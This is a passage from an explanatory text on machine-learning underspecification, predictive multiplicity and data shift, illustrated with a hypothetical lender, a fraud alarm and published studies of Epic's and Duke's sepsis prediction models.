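| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Most of the drop in performance was common to all 50 models. Pixelation lowered their scores by 56 points on average, far more than scores differed between seeds, so underspecification explains only a small part of the failure. It does explain why nobody could have picked the better models in advance. The correlation between a model's standard score and its score on the altered images was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

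Training on much more data reduced the loss of accuracy, but the models still differed from one another. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger classifier that had first been trained on 300 million other images. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, and the standard deviation across versions fell to 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, however, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the smaller classifiers.

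A medical experiment compared ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their ability to separate sick from healthy patients varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also changed. Two models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. If a clinic bought new cameras, a stated risk of 30% could therefore correspond to a different observed frequency of disease than before, and the size of the change would depend on the random starting values.

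The test on the new camera type used only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and results from small samples vary more by chance. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for the sample sizes and still found more variation than chance would readily explain. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, accuracy for patients of one skin type seemed to depend on the seed, but they describe this result as exploratory.

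Underspecification can occur even when training involves no randomness. Genetic risk scores are weighted sums of a patient's genetic variants, and many variants nearly always occur together. Researchers therefore group variants into clusters and use one variant from each. Whichever variant they choose, the score will predict about equally well in the population that supplied the data, although only some variants in the cluster may have a biological effect.

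D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye from British health records, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores predicted about equally well for other British patients but varied far more in performance for patients recorded as non-British. The scores' performance rankings in the two populations were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The usual method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice for British patients and no better for the others.

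### Speech recognition and market forecasts

More recently, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found larger effects in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech recognition system with 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, repeating the training with six random seeds, and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of transcription mistakes per hundred words. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions differed by up to 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the best audiobook score had the worst score of the six.

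All six runs started from the same parameter values, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. Most of the variation remained when no parts were switched off. A larger version of the system showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a range of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

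The experiment's main purpose was to measure fairness. Ginjala and colleagues calculated the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups and divided it by the overall error rate. They then compared how much this gap was affected by the seed and by a design decision, how strongly the system compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap and compression for 8%. For gaps between men and women and between age groups, compression mattered far more than the seed. A company that publishes fairness figures from a single training run may therefore be reporting, for some groups, a result that the next run would overturn.

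More varied training data reduced the problem. When the system learned from 460 hours of clean recordings, the seed had more influence than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker group and fairness measure. The number fell to six when Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more difficult recordings. The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds. The evidence covers one family of systems, in English, with at most six seeds, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than the overall pattern.

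In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied another choice that developers often make by habit, the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training to reduce the loss. They combined four types of neural network with three optimisers to forecast how much the prices of shares in large American companies would fluctuate the next day, and trained each combination with 13 seeds. In 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations, a statistical test found no difference in average error.

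To isolate the optimiser's effect, Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from the same starting values on the same sequence of data. The models' error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of the typical forecast error, but their forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of it. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar returns for the risk taken, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58%. Those returns were before trading costs, so an investor who paid for each trade could earn noticeably less with one model than with another that had scored equally well on the test.

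How many of these models count as equally good depends on how large a difference is tolerated. Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether the difference between two models was within a set tolerance. Passing this test is stronger evidence that two models are equally good than failing to find a difference. None of the 66 pairs passed with a tolerance of 0.001 on their error measure, but 45 did with a tolerance of 0.01. A simple linear formula that experts had designed for this kind of forecast had a lower error (0.567) than the best neural network (0.575). An organisation in that position can avoid much of the arbitrary choice between networks by using the formula.

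### How many decisions depend on the choice of model

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same case. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, describe two measures of it that go back to work by Marx and colleagues in 2020. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree:

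ambiguity = (1/n) · Σ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)], with the maximum over all f and g in S(ε)

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they are the same. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation replaced the model it uses, f₀, with another member of the set:

discrepancy = max (1/n) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)], with the maximum over all g in S(ε)

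If the lender's set contains two models that disagree on 8% of cases, both measures are 8%, and the outcomes of 8,000 of the 100,000 annual applications depend on an arbitrary choice between them. If a third model disagrees with the one in use on a different 8%, discrepancy stays at 8% but ambiguity rises to 16%. The lender can use discrepancy to see how many decisions a change of model could reverse, and ambiguity to see how many applicants could have received a different answer from some equally good model.

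Two models can disagree this often and still be equally accurate. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and they disagree on 8%, then both are wrong together in 6% of cases and each is wrong alone in 4%. Two models with 90% accuracy could disagree on as many as 20% of cases.

The lender would not notice this in its accounts. If both models approve 60,000 applicants, each approves 4,000 whom the other refuses, and the two groups default at about the same rate. Refused applicants notice the refusal but cannot learn why the lender used this model rather than the other, because it had no reason. If the lender retrains the model next year, thousands of people could receive a different decision although nothing about them has changed.

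Adding models to a comparison can raise ambiguity but cannot lower it, so an ambiguity figure means little without the number of models compared. The disagreement rates given earlier for medical image classifiers, for example, came from groups of 50. The number of models within the tolerance also does not show how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues trained groups of 100 models, varying the starting values, the order of the data and the random switching-off of network parts one at a time. Varying the starting values often produced fewer models within the tolerance, but those models disagreed more.

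Choices made before training also affect how much models disagree. In an experiment on predicting people's income, Ganesh and colleagues found that changing how missing entries were filled in could raise the level of conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%. Developers often treat this step as routine cleaning.

Some researchers see a benefit in such disagreement. If every lender in a country buys the same model, the 4,000 people whom it refuses but its rival would have accepted are refused everywhere. If lenders use different models, these people can find a loan elsewhere. Ganesh and colleagues report a proposed rule for choosing between consistency and diversity. Under this rule, consistency is preferable when a question has a factual answer or a single organisation decides, and diversity when the question involves values or many organisations decide. Lending meets a condition for each,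 because whether a borrower defaults is a factual question but many lenders compete. Lenders can also differ from one another while each decides consistently.

### Does a better test score carry over to new conditions?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) present the strongest evidence against treating underspecification as a general problem. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each model's accuracy on the standard test with its accuracy on different data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, the models often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a re-created version of ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from new camera sites, it explained 88% among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

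Accuracy under the new conditions was usually lower but predictable. If this held everywhere, models with equal test scores would be equally accurate in a new market, and the lender could choose the model with the best score.

Miller and colleagues report exceptions to the trend. In one, models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the standard test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than tossing a coin, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The trend was also weak when the researchers added simple random noise to images.

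They offer a mathematical explanation for the line that also indicates when to doubt it. In their simplified setting, the new conditions move the data in a random direction unrelated to the inputs on which any particular model relies, so all models perform worse in a regular way. The lender's move to a comparison website is different because it breaks the link between having a job and having an account at the lender, which makes model B perform worse but does not affect model A.

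Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe what different patterns mean when a researcher plots test scores on the horizontal axis and accuracy under new conditions on the vertical axis:

| Pattern of the models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The change is mild, and a better test score brings better accuracy under the new conditions |
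| Vertical line | The pipeline is underspecified, and equal test scores hide different accuracies |
| Falling line | The test score conflicts with the desired behaviour |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The change is so severe that no model does well |

Teney and colleagues found falling lines, which earlier studies had not reported, in the breast tissue data and, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier researchers missed the pattern because the models they compared were too similar. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all starting points together, the falling lines in their own results merged into a vertical one. The clearest falling lines came from a method that deliberately makes models rely on different features. Ordinary training produced a fainter version, so the experiment is stronger evidence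 that such conflicts exist than that they are common.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In experiments with handwritten digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that test scores and accuracy under new conditions rose together when few labels were wrong. When many were wrong, models with better test scores did worse under the new conditions. For the satellite images, the usual trend held if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

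The choice of benchmarks may make the evidence for a straight line look stronger than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets leave out the changes that would harm a model relying on a misleading shortcut. Averages can also hide failures. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, the line often results from pooling unlike cases and disappears within coherent groups. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high.

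The straight-line finding is still useful to an organisation that has checked it. If several models have followed the line in one new region, Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect the same in similar regions. But the line describes average accuracy, so two models at the same point on it can still give different results for thousands of applicants. The line is also approximate. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models stay within one percentage point of it for some changes in the data, and even one point matters to the lender's budget.

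### Are differences between training runs mostly noise?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, raises a different objection, that a seed with a higher test score is not necessarily better, even though retraining an image classifier often moves its score by a point or more. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same full-length procedure and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

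The scores on the whole test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. By Jordan's estimate, the networks' true accuracies varied by only 0.03 points, and the rest was luck with the particular 10,000 images. For questions with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simple approximation for this luck:

variance of the measured error between runs ≈ error / (2n)

The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that when 30% of them predict default for certain applicants, about 30% of those applicants do default. With an error of 10% and 2,000 test cases, it gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the lender's ten equally good models would therefore appear about 0.8 points better than it is.

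This is a good reason to distrust small differences in test scores, but it does not make the models interchangeable. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. By that rule, the lender's models, with an error of 10%, would disagree on about 10% of applicants. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 36% of the 60,000 networks labelled one particular image correctly. The seed determines which networks do so, though it has almost no effect on their average accuracy.

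Jordan also found that the differences are more than noise under new conditions. The true accuracies of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary images and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. In a separate experiment, adapting a large language model to a new task was unstable and produced a standard deviation of about two points even on ordinary test data.

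The larger effects in the other experiments are also too big to be explained by the chance selection of test cases. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, and chance in a sample of that size could account for less than 0.2 of the 2.4 points on the pixelated versions. Ginjala and colleagues checked this by enlarging one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank to a ninth, while the variation between seeds hardly changed.

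Some arbitrary choices do stop mattering when training goes well. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting values in image classifiers. With a basic optimiser and very small steps, test accuracy ranged from about 59% to 85%, although every network had fitted at least 99.5% of its training images. With a well-tuned standard procedure, these differences in accuracy disappeared. A held-out test would have identified the bad networks, so they would not have been mistaken for equally good models. The speech recognition systems that lay 0.04 points apart on audiobooks would all have passed such a test, and only recordings from other sources revealed the difference.

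## Data shift between training and use

Data shift can harm every model that a pipeline returns. In an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pixelation harmed all 50 image classifiers. An organisation's options for dealing with the harm before it observes new outcomes depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Inputs, outcome frequencies and the relation between them

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a case in the training distribution has description x and outcome y, and let q(x, y) be the same probability in the deployment distribution. There are two ways to split p(x, y) into factors:

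p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

For the lender, p(x) is the mix of applicants, and p(y | x) is the probability that an applicant with description x will default. In the other split, p(y) is the overall frequency of default, and p(x | y) is the mix of descriptions among people who default, or among people who repay. Each kind of shift changes one factor:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Correction without new outcomes |
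|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | p(x) | p(y \| x) | Reweight old cases, if the records contain enough similar ones |
| Outcome frequencies (label shift) | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Estimate the new frequencies from the model's outputs and adjust its probabilities |
| Relation (concept shift) | p(y \| x), for reasons other than new outcome frequencies | Neither relation, in general | None in general |

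The two corrections can contradict each other, and unlabelled data may not show which one applies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients.

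If an outbreak is the cause, there are more sick patients, but their X-rays look the same as before. The model's probabilities are still based on pneumonia being rare, so they are too low in doubtful cases, and the true rate may be above 5%. If the clinic has instead begun to receive patients with more suspicious X-rays, and a given X-ray indicates the same chance of pneumonia as before, the model's probabilities are still correct.

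Lipton and colleagues repeat a rule from earlier research for choosing between the assumptions. Covariate shift suits cases where the inputs cause the outcome, as a low income can cause a default, while label shift suits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They note that the correction is impossible without some assumption about what stays the same.

### Reweighting old cases for a new mix of inputs

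When only the mix of inputs has changed, the lender can estimate its error in the new market from old records. It gives each record a weight equal to the ratio of the two input distributions:

R_q(f) = E_p[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The subscripts show which distribution each average is taken over. The formula works because multiplying p(x) · p(y | x) by q(x) / p(x) gives q(x) · p(y | x), which is the deployment distribution under covariate shift. Developers can put the same weights into the training loss, so that training emphasises the kinds of cases the model will be used on.

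When the lender moves to a comparison website, salaried people who bank elsewhere make up 30% of new applicants, compared with 1% of past borrowers. Each of their records therefore gets a weight of 30, and every other record gets a weight of about 0.71. If model B is wrong on 8 of the 20 such people in the held-out test and on 192 of the other 1,980, its ordinary error is 10% but its weighted error is 18.8%. The lender would know this before making any loans through the website.

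But the estimate is fragile, because 20 records now carry 30% of the total weight. One more mistake among them would add 1.5 percentage points to the estimated error, and the margin of error grows from 1.3 points to roughly 6.5. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes the same problem in training, where a few heavily weighted records, or even one, can dominate the finished model. The usual guarantees for weighting require the average squared weight, E_p[w(x)²], to be finite, but in practice it often is not.

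Even when the average squared weight is finite, it can be too large for weighting to be useful. As a rule of thumb, n weighted cases are about as informative as n / E_p[w(x)²] ordinary ones. If a single input follows a normal distribution and its mean shifts by one standard deviation, 2,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 736 ordinary ones. That number falls to about 37 for a shift of two standard deviations and to less than one for a shift of three.

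The lender also has to estimate the weights, since it knows neither distribution exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) reports that much of the theory assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is already known, and develops a method for cases where neither is true. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, consider ratios without a limit quite common. In their simulations, a model trained without weights could outperform weighted ones even when the weights were exactly right.

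That result makes sense because, if a flexible model has already learned p(y | x) well, the same relation holds in the new market and weighting mostly adds noise. Weights are more useful when the model is too simple to fit every case and has to fit some cases better than others. In either case, weights cannot help with a kind of applicant who never appears in the records, because p(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined.

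### A fraud alarm when fraud becomes rarer

A shift in outcome frequencies can make a model much less useful without affecting how well it recognises either kind of case. Suppose a payment company's fraud alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of fraudulent payments, and a specificity of 90%, so it leaves 90% of legitimate payments alone. The company then gets these results from 10,000 payments:

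| | Fraud in 10% of payments | Fraud in 2% of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| All alarms | 1,700 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The investigators' workload falls by only a third, but they find four fifths fewer frauds, so they may well conclude that the model has broken. A manager who watches overall accuracy would see a slight improvement, because legitimate payments are easier for this model to classify and there are now more of them.

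The company can estimate the new frequency of fraud without investigating any payments. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the frequency of fraud, the share of payments that set off an alarm is

a = s · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (a − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

With alarms on 11.4% of payments, the formula returns the correct 2%. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of outcomes by replacing s and c with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but the training data must contain every outcome, and the model's answers must differ between outcomes. If s + c equals 1, the formula divides by zero, because the alarm is as likely for a legitimate payment as for a fraudulent one.

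Small errors in the matrix can also have large effects, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns. If the company measured specificity on 900 legitimate payments, the standard error would be one percentage point. If it measured 89% when the true specificity was 90%, it would estimate that 0.6% of payments are fraudulent, and if it measured 91%, it would estimate 3.4%.

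*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with methods that search for the outcome frequencies that best explain the model's predicted probabilities. Those methods use more of the information in each output, but they assume the probabilities are correct, so poor calibration can make their estimates inaccurate.

Once it has the new frequency, the company can correct the probability for each payment:

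new odds = old odds × [q(fraud) / q(no fraud)] / [p(fraud) / p(no fraud)]

A payment with a stated fraud probability of 50% has odds of 1. When fraud falls from 10% to 2% of payments, the corrected odds are 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. The company can then reconsider which payments to investigate. The correction does not make the model better at telling fraud from legitimate payments.

All of this assumes that fraudulent payments still look the same. Suppose fraud stays at 10% of payments but criminals learn to avoid the alarm, and sensitivity falls to 40%. Alarms then drop from 17% to 13% of payments, and the formula gives a fraud rate of 4.3%. The company would believe that fraud had more than halved, although undetected fraud had tripled from 2% to 6% of payments.

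A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes may be undetectable in unlabelled data. If living costs rise and borrowers who used to default at a rate of 5% now default at 8%, their application forms can look the same as before. The model's inputs and outputs then have the same distribution as last year, so the lender has to wait for defaults to detect the change.

### How shifts arise inside an organisation

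Organisations cause many data shifts themselves. When an organisation opens a branch or accepts a new group of customers, it usually changes the mix of inputs and may also change what those inputs mean. A second hospital, for example, has different patients and equipment, and its staff order tests at different times, so the same entry in a patient's record may mean something else there.

Changes in upstream data are easy to mistake for changes in people. Suppose a supplier's software update changes the lender's income field from annual to monthly. An applicant who earns $60,000 a year now appears with an income of $5,000. The lender's statistics show many more low-income applicants, which looks like covariate shift. The developers should repair the field. If they reweight the training data instead, they give more influence to past borrowers who really did earn $5,000 a year, and the predictions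 get worse.

The definition of the outcome can also change. If the lender starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, its default rate rises even though borrowers behave no differently.

Decisions based on a model can also alter the data. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. Suppose a lender charges more interest where it expects more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. In one group, the actual default rate is 4% plus half of the predicted rate, so past predictions of 4% led to a default rate of 6%. A model trained on those records predicts 6%, the lender raises its interest rates, and 7% default. Each round of retraining brings the figure closer to 8%, where prediction and outcome agree. The model would then pass a held-out test, although half the defaults result from the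 lender's own pricing. If each additional percentage point in the prediction caused more than one additional point of defaults, the predictions would keep rising with each retraining.

In hospitals, the same kind of feedback can make a model look either less or more accurate than it is. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, point out that an alert may lead doctors to treat patients who then do not develop the condition. In the records, such a successful warning looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on them would learn to give fewer such warnings. The opposite can happen when a doctor's response is part of how the disease is defined. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the hospital uses those orders to identify cases, the alert itself makes the patient more likely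 to be counted as a case.

No weighting can represent the applicants whom the lender refuses, because a strict cut-off keeps their outcomes out of the records. Retraining does not help either, because a group that the model wrongly rejects has no repayments to reveal the error. The lender could approve a random 1% of the 40,000 people it would otherwise refuse each year, with each of those 400 loans representing 100 applicants. If a fifth of the loans defaulted, the information would cost $480,000 a year, less the interest earned on the other loans.

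Weighting can fail even for groups that appear in the records. Suppose loan officers used to interview applicants with short credit histories and approved only those who convinced them. This group's recorded default rate is low only because the officers screened out riskier applicants using information they never wrote down. If the lender drops the interviews and relies on the model, the relation between a short history and default changes immediately.

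### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis. Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

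Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all sepsis cases.

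Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert level low, which produces more false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the AUC does not depend on the alert level. Epic also cited a hospital group in South Carolina where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That result concerns the benefit of the whole warning system, and an association cannot show that the model caused the reduction. A third objection, which Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was that the study had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before deployment.

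The main disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan researchers therefore used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition unsuitable but did not think its analysis was wrong.

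A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, summarised in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), shows how much the timing of predictions matters. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model relied on tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis, which would be close to leakage.

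A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model, a newer version trained on local data, on the same 198,494 encounters under three common definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance.

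The AUC could therefore have fallen from Epic's range to 0.63 even if Michigan's patients were not unusual. The model scored above Epic's range at Michigan too when predictions from the whole stay were included. Much of the difference probably arose because Epic and the hospital measured different things, which comparing patient populations would not have revealed.

### Differences between hospitals

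Other evidence does suggest that the mix of patients affects the model's performance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in two where 4% to 5% had it.

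A change in how common sepsis is could not cause this by itself, because the AUC compares one patient with sepsis and one without, regardless of how many there are of each, so the patients themselves must differ. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, gathered 22 independent studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the AUCs for the five models with more than one study:

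| Epic model | Epic's figure | Pooled independent result | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model's average almost equals Epic's figure, but its results for individual groups of patients range from 0.63 to 0.85. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore find that the model performs much worse on its own patients. Some of the extreme results come from special populations, such as patients with COVID-19. For every model in the table, at least 93% of the variation between results cannot be explained by chance.

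Patel and colleagues name over-fitting, different populations, changes over time and differences in implementation as possible reasons for the lower results. They cannot separate these causes with their data. The true average may also be lower than the one they found, because researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Each hospital system can adjust the second version of the sepsis model, released in 2022, using its own historical data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version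 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

These results are much better, but they do not show how much of the gain came from local tuning, because all four health systems had tuned their copies, and Epic had also changed the type of model and dealt with earlier criticisms of its method. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

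The sites also needed very different alert levels. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to raise one at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's level, it would have caught fewer cases. At the levels that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The new model was already in use, so its alerts might have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that were part of the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model came into use. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model, so this finding does not rule out an effect of alerts in general.

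### A sepsis model that kept its accuracy elsewhere

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, performed well in Ohio without local tuning. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 on 205,005 past visits to four Ohio emergency departments. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives 0.882 for Duke's original held-out test and 0.943 for later patients at Duke. The training data came from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021, so the model kept its accuracy despite a change of location, a five-year gap and a pandemic.

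Even so, the alerts were much more useful in some departments than in others. Valan and colleagues calculated the share of sepsis cases each department would catch if it set its alert level so that 20% of alerts were right. The largest department would catch 76%. The department with the highest AUC would catch only 27%, because only about 1% of its visits involved sepsis, compared with nearly 4% at the largest. As with the fraud alarm, a model that separates cases well can still give mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

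Sepsis Watch and Epic's first model were tested on different groups of patients, so we cannot conclude from the AUCs alone that Sepsis Watch is far better. The Ohio test covered everyone who spent at least an hour in an emergency department, including many patients who were plainly not septic and so were easy to rank below those who were. The 2021 Michigan study covered hospitalised patients, who are sicker on average.

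Dutta and colleagues measured this effect. Under the research definition, their model had an AUC of 0.89 for all encounters, but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The Ohio study also tested the model on past records, so it could not show whether alerts would have changed treatment.

### What benchmarks of real shifts found

Single cases cannot show how common such losses are, so researchers have built collections of data with real shifts. WILDS, one of the best known, dates from 2021 and contains ten datasets, including the breast tissue, animal and satellite images described earlier. In its original experiments, ordinary models detected tumours with about 93% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data and about 70% at a new hospital. Training methods designed to withstand shifts mostly did no better than ordinary training. These results are now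 dated, and newer models start from far more varied data.

Tables of customer or patient records, which most lenders and insurers use, received less attention until 2023, when the benchmark TableShift brought together 15 prediction tasks from areas such as finance and health care. Models lost more accuracy on tasks where outcome frequencies had changed more. Specialised training methods could narrow the accuracy gap between old and new conditions, but they also lowered accuracy in the old ones.

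In 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues compared natural shifts in several tabular datasets and found that the most common kind was a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If this holds generally, reweighting will often work poorly for organisations that use such data, because it assumes that this relation stays the same. A missing input may explain the change. For example, two regions can have different default rates for the same income because housing costs differ, and a lender that recorded housing costs might find that the relation was stable once they were included.

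Evidence is mixed on whether models get worse as they age. Daniel Vela and colleagues reported in 2022 that 91% of the combinations of model and dataset they followed did, but Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in their sepsis model over nearly six months. A hospital can check a sepsis model's predictions within days because it soon knows which patients developed sepsis. A lender whose loans run for several years may issue tens of thousands of loans before it can measure any decline in its model.

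## Unexpected outputs from language models and agents

So far the lender has trained its own models on its records. Many organisations instead rent a general language model that runs on a vendor's computers, and describe the task in writing. The lender might send such a model each application's documents and ask it to flag applicants with irregular income. The lender might also connect the model to its software as an agent, a system that works through a task in several steps and can act along the way, for example by looking up an account and changing a repayment date.

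The lender has much less control over a language model rented from a vendor than over its own credit model. It used thousands of past loans to specify what it wanted from the credit model, but for the rented model it relies mostly on a page of instructions. The same request can produce different answers on different days, and the vendor can change the model even when the lender's software stays the same. If the lender trains the rented model further on its own examples, it may also change behaviour that the examples didn't cover. The lender can learn little about these problems from public benchmark scores, which contamination can inflate.

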